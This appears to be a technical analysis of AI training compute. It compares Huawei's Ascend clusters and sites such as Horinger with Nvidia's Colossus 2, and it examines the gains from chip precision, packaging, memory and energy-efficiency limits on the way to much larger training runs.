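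This approach becomes harder at larger sizes. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026 and one of 15,488 a year later. Any chip in the CloudMatrix can reach any other at full speed, but distant chips in the 8,192-chip system share links that may be congested. Its performance will therefore depend on how well software keeps heavy traffic between nearby chips.

Software has been the main obstacle to training on Ascend chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

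Later reports are more encouraging, but they are claims by interested parties. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites a statement from the Shenzhen government that the post-training was done on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training comes after pretraining and usually takes much less compute. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips have already worked together in a cluster three times the size of Llama's.

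Neither claim includes a utilization figure to compare with Llama's 41%. Epoch AI expects Ascend chips to reach a smaller share of their peak than Nvidia's because the software is less mature, but this expectation is not based on a measurement. DeepSeek's plans are consistent with it. According to TechNode (2026), the company wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users, and has no current plan to train on them.

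### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data center at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its power capacity by counting and measuring the rooftop cooling units in satellite images. To tell which buildings were running, they looked for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored ghosts in the images, which indicate spinning fans. They then worked out which chips were available when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and installation.

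Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). It puts the site's IT power at 170 MW and its capital cost at $6.4 billion, and projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. The more recent figure of 1.475 million lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Horinger isn't China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another campus, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, also using 910Cs.

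Both sites are much smaller than Colossus 2, but they could still support training runs comparable in size to known ones. In 100 days at 40% utilization, Horinger could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half of Grok 4's training compute. The VNET campus could perform 85% of Grok 4's training compute under the same conditions. At 30% utilization, it would need about five months to match Grok 4. Weaker chips make such a run more expensive but still possible, provided that the software works.

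### Quality, supply or demand?

Horinger has fewer and slower chips than Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 holds 590,000 Blackwell GPUs, it has 5.2 times as many chips as Horinger, and each is about 3.5 times as fast as Horinger's average chip. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for 57% of the gap in total computing power, and their speed accounts for 43%.

Chip speed accounts for somewhat more of the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's total output than the number of chips does. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would make about 4 times as many chips, and they would be nearly 7 times as fast on average, so speed accounts for almost 60% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

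This division is too simple, because shortages also make Huawei's chips worse. Huawei gave the Ascend 950 much smaller computing dies than the 910C, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. It also appears to have used slower memory in half of this year's production because it couldn't get enough HBM.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit on the supply of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. SemiAnalysis forecast that by the end of 2025, manufacturing capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would no longer limit Ascend production. But Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators this year will use Chinese HBM. The rest rely on slower memory, smuggled HBM or a stockpile that will run out in 2026.

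Chip quality should account for more of China's shortfall in computing power by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over China's domestic supply to shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. For now, many more chips of an old design would help China a great deal. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 of 2022, but the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that importing three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

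Weak demand is the least likely explanation. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). DeepSeek's timetable in Inner Mongolia also depends on how many chips Huawei can deliver. DeepSeek's order for 160,000 chips equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

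A site's size also depends on how Huawei's customers divide their chips among sites. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs, equivalent to 690,000 H100s, and Horinger used about 11% of them. A single site with all of them would have been nearly half the size of Colossus 2.

Chinese companies also own foreign chips, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting Nvidia and AMD chips but not smuggled ones, which may be numerous. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without a measure such as requiring providers to identify their customers. A strong Chinese model is therefore not evidence that its developer trained it on Ascends.

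At Horinger's ratios of chips, power and cost to compute, a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would require 19 million Ascend 910Cs, 30 GW of IT power and $1.1 trillion. The power and cost are both about 1.6 times as high as at New Carlisle's ratios, but chip production is a much bigger obstacle. At their 2026 production rates, Huawei would need more than 16 years to make the required 14.5 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia would need less than eight months.

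## How much more arithmetic each chip can do

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power comes partly from much faster chips. Whether better chips can keep increasing training compute depends on how designers made chips this fast and how much further the same methods can go.

### Throughput per clock cycle

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it completes per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. The H100's clock runs at 1.83 GHz, or 1.83 billion cycles per second, so its 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s works out to about 540,000 operations per cycle. Half are multiplications and half are additions, because training mostly consists of multiplying pairs of numbers from large grids and adding up the results.

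Matrix units made such numbers possible. An ordinary processor fetches an instruction and two numbers, multiplies them and stores the result. A matrix unit, which Nvidia calls a Tensor Core, multiplies two whole blocks of numbers with one instruction and uses each number many times after reading it. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has units of 256 by 256 multipliers, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood*, so each unit can do 65,536 multiplications per cycle. Doubling the side of such a grid quadruples the number of multipliers but only doubles the data entering at its edges.

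Using fewer bits per number lets designers fit more multipliers on the chip. Binary multiplication, like long multiplication on paper, multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In the conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally (2023) put the energy of a 32-bit integer multiplication at 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that of an 8-bit one at 0.2. The ratio is about 16, which fits this rule because 32 bits is four times 8.

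### Dally's thousandfold gain

The same talk divided a decade of progress, from Nvidia's K20X of 2012 to the H100, into four factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats (32 bits down to 8) | about 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | about 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process (28 nm down to 5 nm) | about 2.5 | 13% |
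| Sparsity | about 2 | 10% |

The factors multiply to 1,000, which is consistent with the 1,015-fold rise in Dally's chart, from 3.94 trillion operations a second to 4,000 trillion.

Training compute per chip grew less than a thousandfold, though. The chart shows the speed of inference (running a finished model) and compares 32-bit arithmetic on the old chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the new one. It also counts sparsity, a feature that lets the H100 skip half the multiplications if half the numbers are zero in a fixed pattern. Without sparsity, the gain is about 500-fold, or about 250-fold for a developer who moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training.

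The Next Platform divides the same thousandfold gain differently, attributing a factor of 4 to precision and 100 to architecture. It counts the move from 32 to 8 bits as a fourfold gain, in proportion to the reduction in bits, while Dally squares that reduction to get 16. The Next Platform's figure for architecture includes the remaining factor of 4 (12.5 × 2 × 4 = 100). In both accounts, manufacturing contributes a factor of only 2.5, which probably understates its role because a finer process also supplies the extra transistors that larger matrix units need.

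Most of these gains are hard to repeat. Complex instructions saved energy by spreading a fixed overhead over more arithmetic. Dally estimated that fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes 30 picojoules. That is 20 times the energy of a single 16-bit multiplication and addition, which takes 1.5 picojoules, but only 27% of the energy of the arithmetic in a matrix instruction, which takes 110 picojoules. Removing all of that 27% overhead would increase the arithmetic per joule by a factor of only 1.27.

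Sparsity contributed little even the first time. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that programmers basically ignored it because forcing half the values to zero made models less accurate. In its Rubin chips, Nvidia has replaced this forced sparsity with circuits that skip zeros wherever they occur. These circuits raise the advertised 4-bit inference speed from 35 × 10¹⁵ to as much as 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but not the training speed.

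Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers could provide one more large gain, after which there are few bits left to remove. Manufacturing can keep improving, but if it were the only source of progress and made chips 2.5 times faster each decade, a chip would take about 50 years to become 100 times faster.

### From the H100 to Rubin

Nvidia has released two generations since Dally's talk, Blackwell and Rubin, and lists Rubin at 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for training at 4 bits. Chu and colleagues put this at 3.5 times the speed of the GB200 version of Blackwell and attribute the increase to three changes. Rubin has 224 processing cores instead of 160, the matrix unit in each core is twice as wide, and the clock is 25% faster. Together, these give 1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5.

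The wider matrix units work only at 4 and 8 bits. At 16 bits, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB200. The table lists peak speeds without sparsity, in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The GB200 speeds come from Chu and colleagues' ratios.

| | H100 | Blackwell GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 210 billion | 336 billion |
| Maximum chip power | 700 W | 1,000–1,400 W | 2,300 W |
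| 16-bit speed | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit speed | 1.98 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit speed | no 4-bit circuits | 10 | 35 |
| 16-bit speed per die | 0.99 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 8-bit speed per die | 1.98 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| 16-bit speed per kilowatt | 1.4 | 1.8–2.5 | 1.7 |
| 8-bit speed per kilowatt | 2.8 | 3.6–5.0 | 7.6 |

From the H100 in 2022 to the Rubin in 2026, 16-bit speed per chip rose fourfold. That is a factor of 1.41 a year, the same as the long-run trend for chips used in training. But the Rubin has two dies in each package and the H100 has one, so speed per die only doubled, growing by a factor of 1.19 a year.

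All of the 16-bit improvement came from more transistors. The H100, Blackwell and Rubin all do about 12 trillion 16-bit operations a second per billion transistors. Nvidia added transistors by using more silicon and, with Rubin, a finer 3 nm process. At 8 bits, Rubin does about twice as much arithmetic per transistor as the H100 because of the wider units.

Energy efficiency at 16 bits has hardly improved either. At full power, Rubin does about 1.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100, and probably no more than Blackwell. Customers can limit Rubin to 1,800 watts, which slows it only slightly. Even with no slowdown, its 16-bit efficiency would be only 1.6 times the H100's. At 8 bits, the gain over the H100 is 2.7-fold at full power and at most 3.4-fold at 1,800 watts.

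The comparison is more favorable for whole data centers. Nvidia's reference design for a 100 MW site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip, while Epoch AI allows 1.7 kilowatts for an H100. On these figures, a Rubin site does 2.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as an H100 site and 6 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. However, 40,000 Rubins at full power would use 92 of the 100 megawatts, leaving little for processors, switches and cooling. The chips would probably run below full power in this design, so they may not reach their listed peak performance.

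### Google's chips on the same scale

The growth in Google's headline TPU figures similarly comes partly from real improvement and partly from changes in what is counted. According to Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, peak 16-bit speed rose about fivefold, from 0.459 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the earlier TPU v5p to 2.307 × 10¹⁵ for Ironwood. Peak 8-bit speed rose tenfold, because Ironwood is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while the v5p runs at the same speed for both.

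Larger matrix units probably explain most of the fivefold gain. XPU.pub inferred that moving to grids of 256 by 256 quadrupled the work per cycle, that 8-bit numbers quadrupled speed again, and that the clock had slowed from 1.75 to 1.1 GHz. But according to Google's figures, 8-bit numbers only double the speed. If Ironwood has as many matrix units as the v5p, its clock must be about 1.25 times faster, not slower.

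A pod of Google's next chip, TPU 8t, should do about 1.4 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as a pod of the current chip, Ironwood. A pod is a group of about 9,000 chips connected by Google's own links. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, announced nearly three times the computing performance per pod, 121 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s against Ironwood's 42.5 × 10¹⁸. But Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* notes that the new figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, while Ironwood's is for 8-bit. NAND Research says that 4-bit numbers double the throughput of the new matrix units, so the 8-bit figure for TPU 8t should be about 60 × 10¹⁸.

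Per die, though, TPU 8t is a much bigger advance. It has a single computing die, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*, whereas Ironwood has two. Each die therefore does about 2.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic. The same correction narrows the gap with Nvidia. Rubin is almost three times as fast as TPU 8t per chip at 4 bits, but only 1.4 times as fast per die. (Dies differ in size, so this is still an approximate measure of silicon.)

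Google claims up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood. If that figure also compares 4-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, most of the gain could come from the change of format. An earlier chip, Trillium, had 4.7 times the peak speed of the TPU v5e but was only 67% more energy efficient, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. Most of the speedup must have come from using more power.

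### Computation per dollar

Nesov's cost estimates imply that Blackwell provides about twice as much 16-bit computation per dollar as the H100. The gain is smaller when running costs are included. According to a digest of *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), a GB200 system has to be 1.6 times as fast as an H100 system to cover its higher total cost. Its 16-bit peak is 2.5 times as high, so at the same utilization it provides about 1.56 times as much computation per dollar.

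That condition took time to meet, and buyers get little for the price of a new generation until its software matures. In August 2025, nobody was yet doing frontier training runs on the GB200 because the hardware was unreliable and the software immature.

Tests of inference in 2026 show larger gains, particularly with 4-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* found that a B200 using 4-bit numbers delivered up to 3.65 times as much performance per dollar as an H200 using 8-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* compared the chips more evenly, with 4-bit parameters on both, and found up to a 2.95-fold gain, though with different models from the first test.

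A newer chip can even be worse value when the precision stays the same. SemiAnalysis put the cost of generating a million tokens with 8-bit numbers at $0.222 on a B200 and $0.276 on the newer B300. The extra arithmetic capacity Nvidia added to the B300 is for 4-bit operations, which don't help an 8-bit model.

Rubin's effect on the cost of training is still mostly a forecast. Nvidia projects that a developer could train a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month with a quarter as many Rubins as GB200s. That fourfold reduction is slightly more than Rubin's 3.5-fold advantage in peak speed at low precision, and over twice its advantage at 16 bits. The saving depends on developers training at 8 or 4 bits, and on what Nvidia charges for each chip.

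### Training with 4-bit numbers

Four bits can represent only 16 different values. Dally warned that a simple switch from 8 bits to 4 makes accuracy "drop precipitously," as The Next Platform reported. The usual remedy is to divide the numbers into small blocks and give each block its own scale factor, so that the 16 values cover the range of the numbers in that block. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, stores an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up about 4.5 bits in total.

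The format works well for inference. The Chinese developer Moonshot releases its Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 models with 4-bit parameters by default. Training is harder because the gradients include many very small values, and rounding errors can build up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

The largest well-documented test of 4-bit training came from Nvidia in 2025. Its researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, and compared it with the same model trained at 8 bits. The 4-bit model's prediction error stayed within about 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and was about 1.5% higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. To achieve this, the researchers kept some sensitive layers at 16 bits.

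This is good evidence that 4-bit training can work, and the run used a realistic amount of data. But it took only about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of Grok 4's compute, so a run 100 times larger than Grok 4's would be about 70,000 times larger than this test. Nvidia also has an interest in the result because it sells the chips that benefit, although it has more reason than anyone to find out whether the method fails.

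Lower precision also tends to speed up training by less than it raises peak speed. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, a GPT-3-sized model on 128 H100s reached 54% utilization at 16 bits and 39.5% at 8 bits by December 2024. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, but training was only 1.46 times as fast. Moving to 4 bits could bring a similar loss, since the parts of training that stay at higher precision take up a growing share of the time.

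The number of chips needed to reach the two targets still depends heavily on precision. The next table assumes 100 days of training and 40% utilization at every precision, which is optimistic at 4 bits. Power is 1.7 kilowatts per H100 and 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin.

| Chip and precision | 100 times Grok 4 | 1,000 times Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 14.5 million chips, 25 GW | 145 million, 250 GW |
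| H100, 8-bit | 7.3 million, 12 GW | 73 million, 120 GW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 3.6 million, 9 GW | 36 million, 90 GW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 0.83 million, 2.1 GW | 8.3 million, 21 GW |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 0.41 million, 1.0 GW | 4.1 million, 10 GW |

With 8-bit training on chips that Nvidia already makes, the hundredfold run would need the power of a single very large site. The thousandfold run would still need about ten such sites, or five if 4-bit training worked at full speed. These estimates slightly overstate the benefit of low precision, because they assume that an 8-bit or 4-bit operation contributes as much to the model as a 16-bit one.

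### Have GPUs stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods of running models with fewer bits, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that this kind of progress is almost over. He claims that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that later gains came from features a designer can add only once: 16-bit precision, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, faster data-copying circuits, 8-bit precision and finally 4-bit precision.

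Dettmers argues that smaller transistors reduce the energy and time needed for arithmetic much more than those needed to fetch numbers from memory, so extra arithmetic circuits eventually sit idle. His research on number formats suggests that about 4 bits is the best compromise, and that any further change would trade speed against memory. He also expects improvements to whole racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

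Dettmers argues that steady improvement in models takes exponentially more compute, and that exponentially better GPUs used to offset most of the added cost. Without those GPU gains, the cost grows exponentially, which Dettmers estimated left "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling."

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarizes three of his arguments. Leading training runs often used only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, so better software could get much more from existing hardware. Developers had barely begun to use 4-bit training. The models of 2025 were trained on older chips, so they did not yet reflect the effect of clusters with 100,000 or more of the latest GPUs. The two continued the debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

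Taken literally, Dettmers's date is wrong. Several of the listed features were on the market by 2018. Nvidia introduced its matrix units, called Tensor Cores, in 2017 with the V100, which did 16-bit arithmetic at 0.125 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Rubin is 32 times as fast at the same precision and 16 times as fast per die, so neither fewer bits nor the invention of matrix units can explain the difference. Blackwell also does 1.5 to 2 times as much computation per dollar as the H100.

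Dettmers's claim that the computing circuits on a chip are trivial in size beside the memory is also too strong. In Google's TPU v2, a chip from 2017, memory takes up 44% of the chip and computing circuits 39%, according to *Hurdles on the road to AGI* (Hennessy, 2026).

A weaker version of the argument holds up much better. The V100 drew 300 watts, so the H100 did about 3.4 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt. Rubin, four years later, does only about 1.2 times as much per watt as the H100. Most of Rubin's advertised gain comes from using 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, as Dettmers would expect, and little more can be gained that way. Hennessy, a Stanford computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbooks on processor design, similarly described the "easy gains" from specialized AI chips in general as "largely harvested."

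The prediction about scaling has not held up well so far. In the year after the essay, the computing power of the largest single site roughly tripled, and the largest cloud companies nearly doubled their capital spending. Dettmers allowed two years, so the prediction could still come true, but now only if money, power or chips run short, since the physics of GPUs did not stop anyone from building a much larger cluster in 2026.

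Fu is right that many chips are poorly used, though 20% isn't a universal figure. Meta used 38 to 43% of its chips' peak to train Llama 3.1. xAI used around 11% of the peak of its roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to an internal memo described to The Information. Some of the spread comes from which peak is used for comparison. The same run on an H100 can be at 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak and 20% of its 8-bit peak. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem by reading the matrix units' activity and clock speed directly from the chip.

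Software can recover part of the loss. In Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, utilization on the same H100s rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54%. Dally reported that software made the older A100 up to 2.5 times as fast in two and a half years. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that AMD's MI355X became 110 times as fast at running DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 26 days. But it started at 20 tokens a second per chip with barely working software, so the gain mostly reflects that poor starting point rather than hidden capacity in the chip.

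Fu's gains are also one-off. Raising utilization from 20% to 54% would multiply useful arithmetic by 2.7, and moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training would multiply it by at most 2. Combined, they would multiply it by about 5 if lower precision doesn't reduce utilization again, so Together AI's "next order of magnitude" would also require new chips.

Evidence from 2026 supports the third part of Fu's reply best. In mid-2026, the largest known training run was still much smaller than existing clusters allowed. Kaplan's account of Claude partly supports Fu because the models kept improving on relatively little compute. It also fits the warning in Dettmers's essay that hardware becomes a liability if better algorithms improve models more than scaling does.

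### How efficient a conventional chip can become

Each operation takes some energy, whatever the chip's design. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate the minimum for CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in almost all of today's chips. Forethought took its roughly 200-fold limit from this paper.

Their model adds the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging the wires between them:

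**energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²**

*N* is the number of transistors that switch during one operation, each charging one wire. *Q* is the energy lost per switch. *C* is the wire's capacitance per unit length (the charge needed to raise its voltage), *L* is the average wire length and *V* is the supply voltage.

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and a voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. They then drew many random combinations from these ranges. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4 bits. By the square rule, this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule at 16 bits, about 207 times what the H100 achieves.

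The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 in either direction. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the limit has about a two-thirds chance of being above 100 times the H100's efficiency and a one-in-six chance of being above 1,000 times. The estimate excludes other technologies, such as optical computing and circuits that recover the energy they use.

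At the central estimate, the thousandfold run, with computation equivalent to 145 million H100s, would need about 1.2 GW instead of 250 GW, assuming that power for cooling and networks fell in proportion. That is about the size of New Carlisle. Physical limits would therefore allow better chips to remove electricity as an obstacle to both targets.

Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of GPU energy efficiency every 2.7 years at a fixed 32-bit precision, so a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years, until the early 2040s. The industry's own roadmap, which they also cite, projects slower progress. By 2037, it expects transistor spacing to shrink from 48 nm to 38 nm and voltage to fall to 0.6 volts, while capacitance stays the same. In the formula, those changes reduce the energy for each wire by a factor of only about 1.7.

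Better design would have to supply the rest by switching fewer transistors per operation. There is some room for this, since Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has around ten times as many transistors for each 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs. Some of the extra transistors hold data or control the work, so a designer can't remove them all.

Energy also limits how cheap computation can become. Running an H100 for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price in 2023. Even if H100s were free, the total cost of buying and running one would fall only 11-fold. A developer who wanted 100 times as much computation for the same money would need chips that are more energy-efficient as well as cheaper.

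One of Dally's examples shows how energy-efficient chips can be with existing manufacturing. A small Nvidia test chip, made with a 5 nm process, reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule on a language model, about six times Rubin's figure at full power. Half its inputs were set to zero, and it ran at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Low voltages require slow clocks, and at its slowest speed, 152 MHz, the chip does less than a tenth as much arithmetic per second as at its fastest, 1.76 GHz. A data center that saved energy this way would therefore need more than ten times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time.

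## What better packaging, memory and networking add

A chip runs at its peak speed only while its arithmetic circuits have numbers to work on, and fetching those numbers can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. Better memory and networking let a chip run closer to its peak speed but don't raise that peak. Better packaging also helps a chip run closer to its peak, and it raises the peak of each accelerator by letting designers put more silicon in it.

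### Why arithmetic circuits wait

Hennessy's slides include a table of energy costs compiled by Mark Horowitz, also of Stanford.

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| 16-bit multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit multiplication | 3.7 |
| Access to a register, the storage closest to the circuits | 6 |
| Access to on-chip cache | 10–100 |
| Access to off-chip memory | 1,300–2,600 |

One access to off-chip memory therefore takes about 1,200 to 2,400 times as much energy as a 16-bit multiplication. The gap is smaller on an AI accelerator that uses HBM, because an HBM access takes a quarter as much energy as an access to ordinary memory, according to Hennessy. If each HBM access brings in 64 bits, or four 16-bit numbers, fetching one number takes as much energy as 75 to 150 multiplications.

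Memory also limits speed. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100 at 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic and 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second from memory. To reach its full arithmetic speed, the chip has to do about 295 operations (989 ÷ 3.35) for every byte it reads.

Suppose it multiplies two square grids of 16-bit numbers with *n* numbers on a side. This takes 2*n*³ operations. The chip reads two grids and writes one, at two bytes per number, which comes to 6*n*² bytes. The ratio is

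**2n³ ÷ 6n² = n ÷ 3.**

The number of operations per byte reaches 295 when *n* is about 885. With 300-by-300 grids, the chip would do only 100 operations per byte and run at about a third of its peak speed.

Generating text uses much less of the chip's computing power, because a model produces one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads every active parameter, which takes two bytes, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. At that rate of one operation per byte, the H100 reaches about 0.3% of its peak speed. The usual remedy is to serve many requests together, so that the chip reads each parameter once for all of them. But each request needs memory for its KV cache, the stored record of its context, and the chip may run out of memory long before it reaches 295 requests.

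Pretraining processes thousands of tokens at once, so its grids are usually large enough. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* also says that large batches let training avoid most of the memory problem, while inference suffers from it. Better memory should therefore help inference far more than pretraining.

### More dies in one package

A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at a time, so a single die can't be much larger than the H100's. Packaging gets around this limit by placing several dies side by side with short, dense connections between them. Blackwell, Rubin and Google's Ironwood all have two computing dies per package.

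The second die is extra silicon, though, and two separate H100s also have twice the peak speed of one. Packaging the dies together helps because data can pass between them faster, and with less energy, than between separate accelerators.

AMD's MI300X, on sale since late 2023, has eight smaller computing dies. Nvidia hasn't yet used more than two, but in March 2025 it announced Rubin Ultra for 2027, with four computing dies and 1 TB of HBM in one package. Stacking computing dies would shorten the connections further, but Hennessy lists cooling, connection density, and reliability and yield as unsolved problems.

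### More and faster memory

Memory in Nvidia's accelerators has improved quickly since 2022. The table combines the peak speeds from the previous section with memory figures from SemiAnalysis, *Memory-Bound Inference* and Nvidia. In Wing's comparison, Rubin has 11 times the memory bandwidth of the A100, or about 22 TB/s.

| | HBM capacity | Bandwidth | Operations per byte at 16 bits | Operations per byte at 8 bits |
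|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 590 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 205 | 410 |
| Blackwell GB200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 310 | 625 |
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 310 | 625 |
| Rubin | about 300 GB | 22 TB/s | 180 | 795 |

Memory bandwidth rose 6.6-fold from the H100 to Rubin, doubling about every 18 months. An older Epoch AI study, copied on Longterm Wiki, found that it had previously doubled every 4.1 years, while arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years.

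Chips' headline arithmetic speeds are still growing faster than their memory bandwidth, but most of the widening comes from using fewer bits. Wing says that the gap grows every generation, and that low-precision arithmetic sped up at least 56-fold from the A100 to Rubin while bandwidth grew 11-fold. At 16 bits, arithmetic sped up only about 13-fold. Rubin can stay busy at 16 bits with grids of about 550 on a side, smaller than the H100 needs. At 8 bits it needs about 1,200, compared with about 890 for the H100. A developer who trains at 8 bits to get Rubin's full speed therefore has to give each chip a larger share of the work, which makes it harder to divide a run among many chips.

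Comparing Nvidia's H200 with its H100 comes closest to isolating the effect of memory, because the H200 has the same computing die but 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth. According to Amazon's cloud guidance, quoted in Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the H200's inference throughput is only about 9% higher than the H100's, at 17% higher cost.

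Extra capacity has also brought modest gains on newer chips. In one of SemiAnalysis' tests, a GB300, with 50% more memory than a GB200, generated 17% more tokens a second in total while serving each user at the same speed, but the GB200 was 7% cheaper per token. Extra memory matters most when the model and its users' contexts don't fit without it, but many models fit comfortably on older chips.

Cheaper storage can hold some of the context that would otherwise have to fit in HBM or be processed again. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, in which eight B300 GPUs ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 512 simultaneous coding sessions. With HBM alone, 60% of input processing was repeated work on context the system had already seen. Keeping that context on shared flash drives raised output per GPU 3.7-fold. WEKA sells this kind of product, but the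 mechanism is plausible, and it gets more useful output from existing chips without using more of the scarce HBM.

### Larger groups of chips

Each of the eight GPUs in an H100 server can send 450 GB a second to the others. It can send 400 gigabits, or 50 GB, a second to other servers, a ninth as much. Splitting a model's layers across servers can therefore leave chips idle while data crosses the slower network.

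Nvidia's NVL72 rack extends the fast links to 72 GPUs and doubles their speed. With Blackwell Ultra chips, the rack has roughly 20 TB of HBM, according to GMI Cloud, which rents out such systems, compared with 0.64 TB in an H100 server. Each GPU does 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so its links are slightly slower relative to its arithmetic. The improvement comes from connecting more GPUs over fast links.

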